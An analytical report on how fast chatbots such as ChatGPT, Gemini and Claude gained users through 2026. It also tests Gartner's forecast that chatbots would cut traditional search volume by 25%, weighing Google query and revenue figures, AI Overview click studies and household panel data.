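A monthly count of users is at least as high as a weekly count because it includes people who don't use the product every week, but it is less than four times as high because most users come back. Fortune converted ChatGPT's 200 million weekly users into "roughly 800 million a month", which would be right only if nobody used it in two different weeks. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, when the weekly number was probably around 950 million. That makes the monthly count about a sixth higher, though the two figures come from different methods.

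Monthly and weekly user counts differ enough to change when a milestone is reached. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) appeared in June, two months before OpenAI's weekly count passed 1 billion. The difference also favours ChatGPT's rivals in comparisons, because Google and Meta publish monthly figures while OpenAI publishes weekly ones.

Companies also change what they count. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that the "more than one billion active users" OpenAI announced on 31 July covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. OpenAI did not say whether it meant weekly or monthly use. The September figure was for "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could again cover more than ChatGPT. But Fry attributed the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT alone, so a wider definition could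 explain some of the jump since July but probably not all of it.

Counting accounts can also misstate the number of people. Someone with separate work and home accounts may count twice, and a family that shares an account may count once. Polls avoid this problem but depend on the wording of the question. In Epoch AI's poll of registered voters in late 2025, about 60% of men and 54% of women said they had used at least one AI service in the past week. That is far above the 38.9% in the November poll who said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week, even though both sets of results represent the same population. Some people who had used a chatbot that week may not think of themselves as weekly users, and a list of named services may have helped people remember using one.

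Users of chatbots built into other products are the hardest to count. Meta added its Meta AI assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and announced a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, faster than any rival. Epoch AI doubts that all of them meant to use it, since a single accidental tap might be enough to count. Epoch AI's poll found Meta AI far behind ChatGPT and Gemini in the United States, though Meta is stronger in other countries. The News in Data notes that Meta has not updated its user total since May 2025.

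Google's Gemini also comes built into products people already have, such as Android phones. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users, while Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Google's growth rate is still informative if its count has always been about a third higher than outside estimates, but if Google has gradually widened its definition of a user, part of the growth comes from that change.

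### Users who choose a rival

Subject to those cautions, the rivals grew faster than ChatGPT in the year to summer 2026. Gemini's starting figure comes from CNBC and its latest from PYMNTS. The figures for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, are estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb and cover only the mobile app.

| Chatbot | Measure | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
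| ChatGPT | Weekly, from OpenAI | 700 million | almost 1,000 million | 23 months |
| Gemini | Monthly, from Google | 450 million | 950 million | 11 months |
| Claude | Monthly, from Similarweb | 9 million | 157 million | 3 months |

Claude's doubling time is short mainly because it started with so few users. Gemini gained the most users, about 500 million, compared with about 300 million for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's slowdown is therefore a poor measure of chatbot use as a whole, which kept growing faster than ChatGPT did.

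Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Even so, ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled over that year, so the market as a whole must have grown faster.

Many people also use more than one chatbot, so adding up the companies' totals would count a good many people two or three times. In Epoch AI's poll, 35% of voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. Together these make 59%, slightly more than the share who had used any AI service, even before counting Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI.

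### Use per person

Total chatbot use can grow because more people use chatbots or because each person uses them more. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported that ChatGPT's daily prompts rose from about 1 billion in December 2024 to 2.5 billion some eight months later. Much of that growth came from new users. If ChatGPT had about 320 million weekly users in December, as steady growth between OpenAI's published figures implies, the number of users more than doubled over the period, while the average user's prompts rose by about 13%, from 22 a week to 25.

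ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, up 6% since March, while Gemini users averaged 11 minutes, up about 120%, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT's web traffic was flat from September, but people were moving from the website to the app, so web traffic understates use.

The main evidence for the period after user growth slowed comes from OpenAI, which sampled 0.1% of accounts opened since mid-October 2025 and followed them until the end of May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task OpenAI sorts messages into. Only accounts opened by the end of November were six months old by the end of May, so this result describes people who joined within about six weeks of each other.

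The 50% rise in messages is stronger evidence of growing use than the rise in the number of tasks, because the task count is cumulative and cannot fall. Someone who tries making an image once and never again still counts as having broadened their use. However, if the average leaves out people who gave up on ChatGPT, the rise in messages partly reflects who stayed.

Slower user growth can itself raise the average number of messages per user. Suppose everyone sends 10 messages a day in their first six months and 15 after that, and nobody leaves. If the number of users doubles every six months, half of them are new and the average is 12.5. If it doubles every 30 months, only 13% are new and the average is about 14.4. Use per person would rise by 15% even though each user follows the same pattern as before.

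Paying for a chatbot is stronger evidence that people value it than using it is. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. By early December it had more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews. Even if the later figure includes business customers, the number of paying users grew by about 70% while weekly users grew by a third. The proportion of users who pay was therefore still rising well after user growth had slowed.

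### Whether adoption has followed capability

ChatGPT's user numbers have not grown in step with the capability measures. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on TH1.1 rose from about three and a half hours to 12, while ChatGPT went from 700 to 900 million weekly users. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but ChatGPT's growth slowed that month to about 20 million users a month. When GPT-5 came out, it had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but The Information blames it for driving users away.

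This is partly because most people never use the abilities that improved. Epoch AI found that only a small fraction of users regularly turn on the best models' reasoning features. Comparing one company's users with the whole industry's best models is also somewhat unfair, because Anthropic held the record in February and its app was growing very quickly.

Better models seem to influence which chatbot people choose. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose in late November 2025, just after Google released a new version of the model. The number of Claude users multiplied during the year in which Anthropic took the lead on capability, though from a small base and with more publicity than before. Capability may therefore affect how people divide their time and money among chatbots more than it affects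 how many people use them.

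## Forecasts that chatbots would shrink search, checked against traffic data

ChatGPT's rapid early growth inspired a much-quoted forecast by the research and advisory company Gartner (2024). On 19 February 2024, Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people took their questions to AI chatbots and other virtual agents instead.

### The forecasts and the reasoning behind them

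Gartner's press release gave no figure for current search volume, no method and no margin of error. The company kept the full report for paying clients and used the release to advertise a marketing conference. A striking forecast helps Gartner sell advice, though an inaccurate one could reduce its credibility.

In *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*, Kantrowitz (2024) asked the Gartner analyst Alan Antin how he had arrived at the 25% forecast. Antin started from ChatGPT's record-breaking rise to 100 million monthly users and a third-party estimate of more than 8 billion searches a day. A quarter of 8 billion is 2 billion, so each of those users would have had to give up 20 searches a day. Antin conceded that ChatGPT couldn't cause such a drop alone. The forecast depended on another large company, such as Apple, putting a chatbot on devices people already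 owned. There were over 1.5 billion iPhones, so a drop of 2 billion searches a day would be only about 1.3 per iPhone. Kantrowitz objected that Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to remain the iPhone's default search engine.

ChatGPT then grew far more than Antin's argument required. By mid-2025 its users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each had replaced a search, the forecast would have come true even without Apple's help. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, slow adoption can't be the reason.

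Two months before the 25% forecast, Gartner (2023) had predicted that by 2028 "brands' organic search traffic will decrease by 50% or more", meaning visits from unpaid search results. This forecast covers only clicks to brands' websites, so it could come true even if people searched more than ever. The only published evidence was a survey of 299 consumers, in which 79% expected to use AI-enhanced search within a year and 70% had at least some trust in its results. Those answers suggest that habits might change, but a 50% loss can't be calculated from them. By August 2024, Gartner's description of its webinar *AI in Marketing* (2024) had changed the forecast to "many brands" losing half their organic traffic, which is much easier to satisfy.

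### Early doubts

On the day of the 25% forecast, Search Engine Land's *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?* warned that even well-informed predictions are guesses and that people rarely check them later. But in an informal poll on X, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026*, almost 40% of the search marketers who replied expected a fall of at least 25%.

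In *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear*, Datos, a company that sells clickstream data, compared the forecast with records of the pages its panel visited in 2023 and found mixed signs. Google's share of visits to four sites (Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI) fell from 91.5% to 90.7% over the year. OpenAI's share settled at 1.1% to 1.4%, but the share of the audience using its site in a given month rose by seven points to 17.9%. The typical visitor tried it a few times and then lost interest. Datos saw almost no sign of a coming 25% decline and thought 2026 was too early for AI to threaten Google seriously.

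Its scepticism about ChatGPT looks misplaced given how quickly the number of users grew afterwards, though its scepticism about a fall in search has held up better. But the share of visits was weak evidence for either view, because Google can keep the same share of a shrinking total.

### What "search volume" could mean

People who discuss the forecast often confuse three quantities: the number of searches people make, the number of clicks from search engines to other websites, and search engines' share of all information seeking. For example, people might make 100 searches a day, click through to a website after 50 of them, and never use a chatbot. A few years later, they might make 110 searches a day, click through after 40, and ask chatbots 40 questions. Searches would have risen by 10%, clicks would have fallen by 20%, and search engines' share of the combined total of searches and chatbot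 questions would have dropped from 100% to 73%.

Gartner's forecast was almost certainly about queries. Its release described chatbots as replacing "user queries", and Antin's explanation to Kantrowitz was about searches per day. But Search Engine Land introduced the forecast by asking whether search traffic "to your website" would drop 25%, a question about clicks. Someone who read only that article could see a website's visitor numbers fall in 2026 and conclude that Gartner had been right.

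The dates are also vague, because Gartner named no base year and "by 2026" could mean the beginning or end of that year. A 25% fall requires a decline of about 13% a year over two years, or about 9% a year over three.

The hardest word to interpret is "traditional". Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, and it offers AI Mode, in which people can ask long questions and follow them up as they would with a chatbot. In July 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that Google had combined the two into a single search experience (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). A search that starts with an ordinary query and continues as a conversation is hard to classify as either traditional search or chatbot use. Search Engine Journal pointed out early on that AI search products such as Perplexity look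 things up with a traditional search engine, so a question to a chatbot can create a traditional search as well as replace one.

### Google's queries and revenue

According to Search Engine Journal, Pichai said that total and commercial queries both grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. In early 2026, he said queries had reached an all-time high (Search Engine Journal (2026)). In October he reported the fastest year-on-year growth in five years. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that he gave neither a growth rate nor a total.

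Even without numbers, an all-time high rules out a 25% fall from any earlier year, so the missing base year doesn't matter. Other search engines are too small to change the result. Google had about 90% of visits in Datos's data, though the data left out engines such as China's Baidu. Even if Google handled only 80% of the world's searches, and its volume stayed flat while every competitor closed, the total would have fallen by only 20%.

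Alphabet has an interest in telling investors that AI is helping its search business. An outright lie seems unlikely, since a false statement on an earnings call could lead to lawsuits, but a generous definition of a query is more plausible. If someone who used to make one search now asks AI Mode a question and two follow-ups, Google may count three queries for the same need. Abu-Fadel notes that Alphabet did not break down the growth by product or show whether AI answers were prompting extra searches. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that AI Mode queries are also about three times as long as traditional ones, so the number of queries may not be a good measure of how much people ask.

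Revenue is harder to inflate. Google's revenue from "Search and other", which also includes ads in products such as Gmail and Maps, rose 28%, from $49.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (Fortune (2024)) to $63.35 billion two years later (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). If queries had fallen by 25% over that period, Google would have had to earn 71% more per query.

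Higher ad prices explain only part of the recent revenue growth. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which takes its figures from Alphabet's filing with US regulators, reports that people clicked on 8% more ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the average price of a click rose by 4%. Multiplied together, these increases give the reported 12% growth in revenue. People could click on more ads while searching less, but only if they clicked on ads much more often per search.

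Search revenue growth slowed during 2026, from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) discusses the causes Google gave, which include exchange rates, less spending by some Asian retailers, the end of the World Cup, and the growth of AI Mode, which earns less per query than ordinary search. Forrester estimates that exchange rates account for one or two of the five points lost between the second and third quarters. He runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so he benefits if people think AI Mode is changing the business, but a Google executive also named AI Mode as a cause. If AI Mode queries bring in less money, slower revenue growth is not evidence that people are searching less.

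### Apple's testimony

The best-known evidence for a decline came from Apple. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, its head of services, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in the Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time. He attributed the fall to people using AI. Google responded the same day that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

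Both statements could be true, because iPhone owners also search through Google's app and other browsers. If they moved from Safari to the Google app, Safari's searches would fall while Google's total from Apple devices rose. Neither company published the numbers behind its statement.

Both companies also had money at stake. The court was deciding whether to restrict Google's payments to Apple, and Apple could argue that restrictions were unnecessary if AI was already weakening Google's dominance. Google could benefit from the same argument, but it also needed to reassure shareholders, and its reply put that first. One month of Safari data from a witness with this much at stake is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and Google's later reports of growth are evidence against one.

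### Panels, market shares and keywords

Clickstream panels provide a check that doesn't depend on Google. CXL's *AI search is rewriting the rules of B2B content strategy* cites data from Datos and the audience-research company SparkToro in which total searches grew throughout 2024. In early 2025, 90.15% of desktop searchers in the United States and 92.49% in Europe used Google. According to notes by jc-aiwiki (2026) on the April 2026 report by Datos and SparkToro, AI tools accounted for less than 2% of desktop web visits in the United States and Europe.

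These panels cover desktop computers, so they miss phones and apps, where much chatbot use happens. Visit counts are also a poor measure of how much people do on each visit, since a single visit to ChatGPT may replace several searches or none. Datos belongs to Semrush, which sells tools for search marketing and would benefit if companies kept investing in search marketing. Still, the growth in the panel matches Google's own account for 2024, and both are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

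Market share among search engines is even less informative. If chatbots took a quarter of each search engine's queries, Google's share of the remaining queries would not change.

A study by Fractl, a marketing agency, does not confirm Gartner's forecast of a 25% decline, although Fractl announced that the decline had "already been surpassed", reaching 29% in April 2026. The study used Semrush's estimates for about a million popular search terms. The 29% is the share of search volume that belongs to terms whose searches fell by more than 15% in a year, which PPC Land (2026) misreported as a 29% fall in search volume. Terms that rose by more than 15% also made up 29% of the volume, so the same reasoning would show that search had grown by 29%.

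Fractl also concludes that total demand was flat, with a net change of 16.8 million searches a month out of 35.4 billion, but this doesn't follow either. The "net change" appears to be the total volume of the growing terms (about 10.31 billion searches a month) minus that of the declining terms (about 10.29 billion), which doesn't measure how much each group gained or lost. Fractl puts the average loss among declining terms at 41%. If that average also held for volume, and the 10.29 billion is what remained in April, those terms lost about 7 billion searches a month. The growing terms would have had to more than triple to offset that loss, and Fractl does not give their average gain. The study shows that people are searching for different things, but it can't establish whether they search more or less overall.

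By January 2026 Gartner itself was calling AI tools "far from replacing traditional channels". In the same release, about a survey of 377 American consumers, Gartner (2026) advised marketers not to treat AI as a replacement for search. It did not mention the 2024 forecast.

### Clicks lost to AI-written answers

Websites can lose visitors while searches increase. In 2025 Pew Research Center studied Google searches in the browsing records of a panel of American adults. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures.

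The click rate was therefore 47% lower with an overview, but part of that difference may arise because Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short text can answer, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites one in which overviews cut clicks on unpaid results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. This is probably the experiment described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), in which Agarwal and Sen studied 1,000 users for two weeks. The 38% drop is about four-fifths of the difference Pew found, which suggests that overviews caused most of that difference. Users were no more satisfied with overviews than without them.

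The loss of clicks across all searches also depends on how often overviews appear, which was on 18% of searches in Pew's data. Even if overviews caused the whole difference in click rate, the average would fall only from 15% to 13.7%, a loss of 8%. The next table shows what share of searches would need an AI Overview for total clicks to fall by a quarter or a half, assuming that the number of searches stayed the same and that all searches would otherwise have the same click rate. Its last row uses Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a study of 300,000 search terms in which overviews reduced clicks on the top-ranked page by 58%. Ahrefs sells search-marketing software, and the top result may lose more clicks than lower results.

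| Estimated loss of clicks per search with an overview | Share needed for a 25% fall | Share needed for a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (experiment) | 66% | Impossible |
| 47% (Pew) | 54% | Impossible |
| 58% (Ahrefs, top result only) | 43% | 86% |

For search traffic to fall 50% across all websites by 2028, overviews would therefore have to appear on most searches and have a larger effect than the experiment found, unless people also searched less. Individual sites can lose much more than the average, because overviews are concentrated on certain kinds of question. According to Chartbeat figures that PPC Land cites, publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their visits from search in two years. Changes in Google's rankings may have contributed. ChatGPT replaced very little of that traffic, providing less than 1% of publishers' page views.

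Some measures have stopped getting worse. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that click rates on pages with overviews stopped falling in January and February 2026, and in some cases rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. In the Datos and SparkToro panel, the share of American searches that ended without a click fell from 24.5% to 22.4% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to jc-aiwiki. Three months is a short period, and the panel leaves out phones, but these results make it risky to extend the steep losses of 2025 in a straight line to 2028.

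Google has replied to publishers that its AI features send websites billions of clicks every week, but websites could still have lost a lot of traffic. At 8 billion searches a day, people make 56 billion a week. If AI answers appeared on a large share of those searches, a few billion clicks would mean that only a small fraction of them led to a website. Google has not published how many clicks it sent before it introduced these features.

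### Scoring the forecast

The only available evidence on search engines' share of all information seeking is rough. Schwartz's November article on ChatGPT's growth put its use at 20% of Google's search volume. If every prompt counted as a search for information, Google's share of the combined total would be 83%. But ChatGPT had only about 45% of the chatbot app market at the start of 2026. If users of other chatbots are equally active, all chatbots together would handle 44% as many requests as Google, and Google's share would fall to 69%. If only half of all prompts seek information, it would be 82%. A fall of a quarter, to 75%, lies between those two estimates, so whether search engines' share has fallen that far depends on what people use chatbots for. It also depends on whether searches on YouTube, Reddit or shopping sites are counted.

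| Reading of "traditional search engine volume" | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All queries on search engines, including AI Mode | Record volume at Google, with growth speeding up | Wrong |
| Queries outside AI Mode | No published count, but AI Mode would need at least a quarter of Google's queries | Probably wrong |
| Searches without any AI-written answer | Overviews already on 18% of searches in Pew's 2025 data | Possibly right |
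| Clicks from search engines to websites | Large losses where overviews appear, with no reliable total | Unproven overall, right for many small publishers |
| Search engines' share of information seeking | Between about 69% and 83%, on rough assumptions | Undecided |

The first row deserves the most weight because it is closest to what Gartner wrote and to how Antin explained it. Leaving AI Mode out of the search count gives the forecast a better chance, but AI Mode would then have to handle a quarter of Google's queries, which is at least 2 billion a day. In autumn 2025 it had 75 million daily users, who would each have needed to make 27 queries a day. By July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, so the figure is no longer absurd, but they would still need to average two queries a day, and some may open AI Mode only once a month.

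Gartner's forecast could be correct if only searches without an AI-written answer are counted, but for a different reason from the one Gartner gave. Google could cause the drop by adding AI answers to its results pages, even if nobody switched to a chatbot. If total searches stayed the same, the count would fall by 25% once a quarter of searches had AI answers. If total searches grew by 10%, 32% of them would need AI answers to produce the same drop.

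Google could settle most of these questions by publishing monthly totals since 2023 for ordinary searches, searches with an AI Overview, and AI Mode queries, along with the number of clicks each sent to other websites. Follow-up questions would need to be counted separately. Measuring search engines' share of information seeking would take an independent study that followed the same people across phones, apps and computers and recorded what they were trying to find out. Gartner could help by stating which base year and measure its forecast referred to.

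## Why chatbot growth does not remove searches one for one

Chatbots grew faster than Gartner's reasoning required, yet Google kept reporting record numbers of queries. To predict a fall in search from chatbot growth, a forecaster also needs the substitution rate, the number of searches people give up for each chatbot conversation. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google how long to roast a chicken, the rate for that conversation is one. A long conversation can replace several searches, which puts the rate above one. Asking a chatbot to reword an email has a rate of zero, because nobody would have typed that into a search engine. If a chatbot suggests three hotels and the person then looks up each one on Google, the rate is minus three.

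The total number of searches depends on the average rate, s:

searches = D − s · C.

C is the number of chatbot conversations, and D is the number of searches people would make if chatbots didn't exist. Forecasting from growth in C alone means assuming that s is large and that D stays constant.

### How many searches chatbots could be replacing

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, compared with the 8 billion daily searches in the estimate Gartner used. OpenAI and the economist David Deming studied 1.5 million conversations and found, according to Tech Digest, that 77% of use was for seeking information, practical guidance or writing. If every such prompt had replaced a search, Google would have lost 1.9 billion searches a day, or 24%. If only a third had, the loss would have been 8%.

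In November 2026 OpenAI's Adam Fry gave a more direct figure, saying that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Schwartz reports that Fry counts a query when ChatGPT searches the web to answer it, which it often does for questions about people, places, finance or health. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a story in The Verge, adds that the count leaves out tasks such as defining a term, and that Fry did not say where the figure for Google came from. Because Fry counts only queries that lead to a web search, his figure does not need to be reduced further for prompts that ask for poems or code. Including other chatbots raises it to about 44%, if their users are as active as ChatGPT's.

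The table shows the search losses these ratios imply at different substitution rates. The rate s is now measured per query because OpenAI counts queries. Each loss is a percentage of D, the searches people would otherwise have made.

| Substitution rate | Loss if chatbots handle 20% as many queries as Google | Loss if they handle 44% | Chatbot queries needed for a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 31% | 0.33 times Google's |
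| 0.5 | 9% | 18% | 0.67 times |
| 0.25 | 5% | 10% | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 2% | 4% | 3.3 times |
| 0 | None | None | Impossible |
| −0.25 | 5% gain | 12% gain | Impossible |

A loss in this sense doesn't always make search volume fall from one year to the next. If D grew by 10% in a year and chatbots newly removed 9% of it, search volume would end the year about where it started. Google's record volumes therefore rule out a large fall, but they don't show that the substitution rate is zero.

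PPC Land cites a February 2026 estimate that put ChatGPT at 12% of Google's query volume. If that figure and Fry's are comparable, ChatGPT gained queries equal to at least 8% of Google's volume in nine months. At a substitution rate of one, this would have reduced Google's growth by about eight percentage points, and at 0.25, by about two. Google reported its fastest query growth in five years during that period, which fits the lower rate better, unless its own AI features added many queries.

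### People's searches before and after they take up a chatbot

Comparing chatbot users with other people is a poor way to estimate how many searches chatbots replace. Measure Protocol's *Google and ChatGPT Search Insights* (2026) reports that active ChatGPT users also search Google significantly more, and concludes that ChatGPT expands search. But someone planning a wedding or changing careers has more questions than usual and may use both to answer them. Heavy searchers may also be the first to try chatbots.

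A better method follows the same people over time and compares them with people who take up a chatbot later. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, using desktop browsing records from 2,041 households in 2022 and 2023. They counted a household as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks of chatbot use. Searches declined slowly after adoption, and from about the twentieth week they were more than 20% below their earlier level. Almost no chatbot could search the web at the time, so people could not have switched to chatbots for most questions about news or prices.

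*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) applied the same rule to 1,008 American households between October 2024 and July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Paying subscribers got web search first, and from 5 February 2025 anyone could use it without an account. The table shows the change in each household's weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, relative to households that had not yet adopted ChatGPT.

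| Weeks since adoption | All adopters | Adopted before 5 February | Adopted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | No estimate |
| **Weekly searches before adoption** | **35.3** | **37.2** | **34.3** |

People searched more at first, but after week 20 they searched 39% less than they had earlier (95% interval about 13% to 65%). *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also found a short-lived increase in searching around adoption, along with a lasting increase in the number of websites people visited. Researchers who stop measuring after a month or two could therefore conclude that chatbots add to search, even though half a year of data shows a decrease.

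Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the decline, because households chose when to start using it. Someone who begins a job hunt might use both ChatGPT and search engines heavily, then need neither when it ends. That would explain a return to the old level of searching. It would explain a fall well below that level only if searching had already risen before adoption, and they detected no such rise. The faster decline among later adopters suggests that adding web search made ChatGPT a better substitute for search engines, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups' search trends seem to have differed even before adoption.

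In February, OpenAI made web search available to people using ChatGPT without an account. Because OpenAI chose the date, Shi and colleagues could avoid the problem of timing. They compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. The estimated change in conventional searches was zero, with a 95% interval extending nearly four searches a week in either direction.

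This result is very weak evidence about the substitution rate, because ChatGPT use rose by only 0.12 sessions a week, or one extra session every two months. Even if each extra session had replaced a search, the fall in searches would have been about a thirtieth of the smallest change the study could detect. Among households that had searched less than the median, conventional searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, while ChatGPT sessions rose by 0.11. That is 34 fewer searches for each extra session. Some of the fall may have come from these households' existing ChatGPT sessions, which web search could have made more useful, but a ratio that high suggests that something else contributed.

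The result also depends on the comparison group. In a July version of the paper, which PPC Land summarises, the researchers pooled all three stages of the rollout and compared newly eligible households with ones that had never used ChatGPT or Claude. They found a 9.4% fall in searches, reaching 17% by the twentieth week. The average effect disappeared in the November version, where they used Gemini users as the comparison group and included only the February stage.

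In data from January 2024 to June 2025, Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools, found no drop in people's Google use after they first used ChatGPT. Someone who tried ChatGPT only once may count as an adopter in this analysis, which would dilute any effect among regular users. A randomized trial that gave only some people a chatbot would be more convincing. The experiments with AI Overviews changed only what people saw on Google's results page, so they measure lost clicks rather than lost searches.

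In Epoch AI's late-2025 poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, compared with 32% who had used it for help with writing. But people can look things up with both chatbots and search engines, and few could say how many Google searches they would have made without a chatbot.

The panel results allow a rough estimate of s. Google search had nearly 5 billion users in 2025, according to Independent on Saturday (2025), and ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion a week. If all ChatGPT users also used Google, searched as much as its average user and then cut back by 39%, Google would lose about 9% of its searches. In the first column of losses above, that corresponds to an s of about 0.5. The true value is probably lower, because many ChatGPT users are new or use it only occasionally, though it would be higher if ChatGPT users had been unusually heavy searchers.

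### Searches that chatbots replace less easily

Many people use a search engine to reach a site they already have in mind. Datos noted that the most popular search from a typical start page is "Google". In the households that Padilla and colleagues followed, question-like searches fell after they adopted a chatbot, but searches for a single brand name did not.

Chatbots also send people to websites much less often. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, even though one session can contain many questions. After the February expansion, visits from search engines to online tools fell by an estimated 46% and visits to brands' shopping sites by 27%, while visits to social media did not detectably change. A chatbot can do a calculation or describe a phone, but people still have to go to YouTube to watch its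 videos. With a different statistical method, however, the two estimated declines can't be distinguished from zero.

If chatbots couldn't replace 40% of searches, the other 60% would have to fall by 42% for the total to fall by 25%. Chatbots may even add to the kinds of searches they can't replace. PPC Land cites a study by the analytics firm Similarweb in which 55.9% of website visits influenced by AI came through a later search for the brand's name. Someone who hears of a product from ChatGPT and then searches Google for it makes a search they might not have made otherwise.

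Google's rising revenue is good evidence that people still shop through Google, but weaker evidence that they still ask it as many questions. The UCLA Anderson Review, summarising work by Padilla and colleagues, notes that people saw as many search ads as before because those ads accompany brand searches, which people kept making. Google could therefore lose many factual questions with little immediate effect on its income.

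### Habit, defaults and Google's own chatbots

People use the search engine that their browser or phone offers by default without having to choose it. In January 2025 Marketplace (2025) interviewed a man who had made ChatGPT his browser's default search tool, but described him as an exception. Google's share of the search market was about 90% both before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years afterward. People who start using chatbots usually keep using search engines too. Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users from May 2025 and found that chatbot users visited a chatbot in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, and that most of those sessions also included a search engine.

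Google has added chatbot features to its search engine. Queries in AI Mode doubled in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and the feature had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. Google's separate Gemini app reached a billion users in October, Xinhua reports. Some of the growth in chatbot use therefore takes place within Google, and people who switch from ordinary search to AI Mode are still searching with Google.

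Google says its AI features lead people to search more. This is plausible because people will ask questions they wouldn't have bothered to put into keywords. However, follow-up questions may account for part of the increase.

### Searches that nobody types

Because chatbots look things up with search engines, a question that moves from Google to ChatGPT may still produce a search, or several if the chatbot tries different wordings. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing along with its own index, and some people suspect that it also sends queries to Google. The move therefore reduces the number of queries that people type into search engines but may increase the number that search engines process.

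Personal agents, which carry out errands for a user, could widen the gap between the two counts. An agent planning a holiday might compare dozens of flights and hotels after a single instruction. Studies of people's browsing will miss these searches if the agent runs on its own servers, and may mistake them for the user's own if it controls the user's browser. Search volume could grow while people search less, and advertisers gain little from showing ads to a program. Future claims about search volume will mean little unless companies report automated queries separately.

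### The case that search will still shrink

The strongest evidence that chatbots displace searches is that people start searching less only some time after adopting one. Two panel studies of different periods found a large decline by about the twentieth week, and the later one found that people who could use web search from the start cut back sooner. OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day six months after joining fits this pattern. While a chatbot is gaining users quickly, many of them are still in their first weeks of use, when they search more than before. Total search volume can therefore show little sign of decline until growth slows and most users have had time to change their habits.

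If 3 billion of Google's 5 billion users became regular chatbot users and each searched 39% less, total searches would be 23% lower than otherwise, close to the fall Gartner predicted. Three billion is two and a half times ChatGPT's present number of weekly users, though users of other chatbots would count too.

Younger people are more likely to search for information with AI. In an opinion piece for the Mississippi Free Press, Lee cites an AP-NORC poll in which about 60% of American adults who use AI said they search for information with it, rising to 74% of those under 30. Older people may follow. Epoch AI found that 34% of voters aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. Roughly the same share of that age group was online in 2007, and most older Americans eventually went online.

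Chatbots suit complex questions because a person can explain the circumstances and ask for more detail. When Chrome users in a study by Gholami and colleagues switched between a search engine and a chatbot and did not switch back, 60% of the switches were to the chatbot. Google's own users seem to want to ask detailed questions too, since Kanchwala reports that their AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones.

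Habit may also protect Google less than its market share suggests. Bing had about 3% of the search market in 2023 after more than a decade of effort, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. If Fry's figure is right, ChatGPT's search volume passed Bing's within two years of gaining web search.

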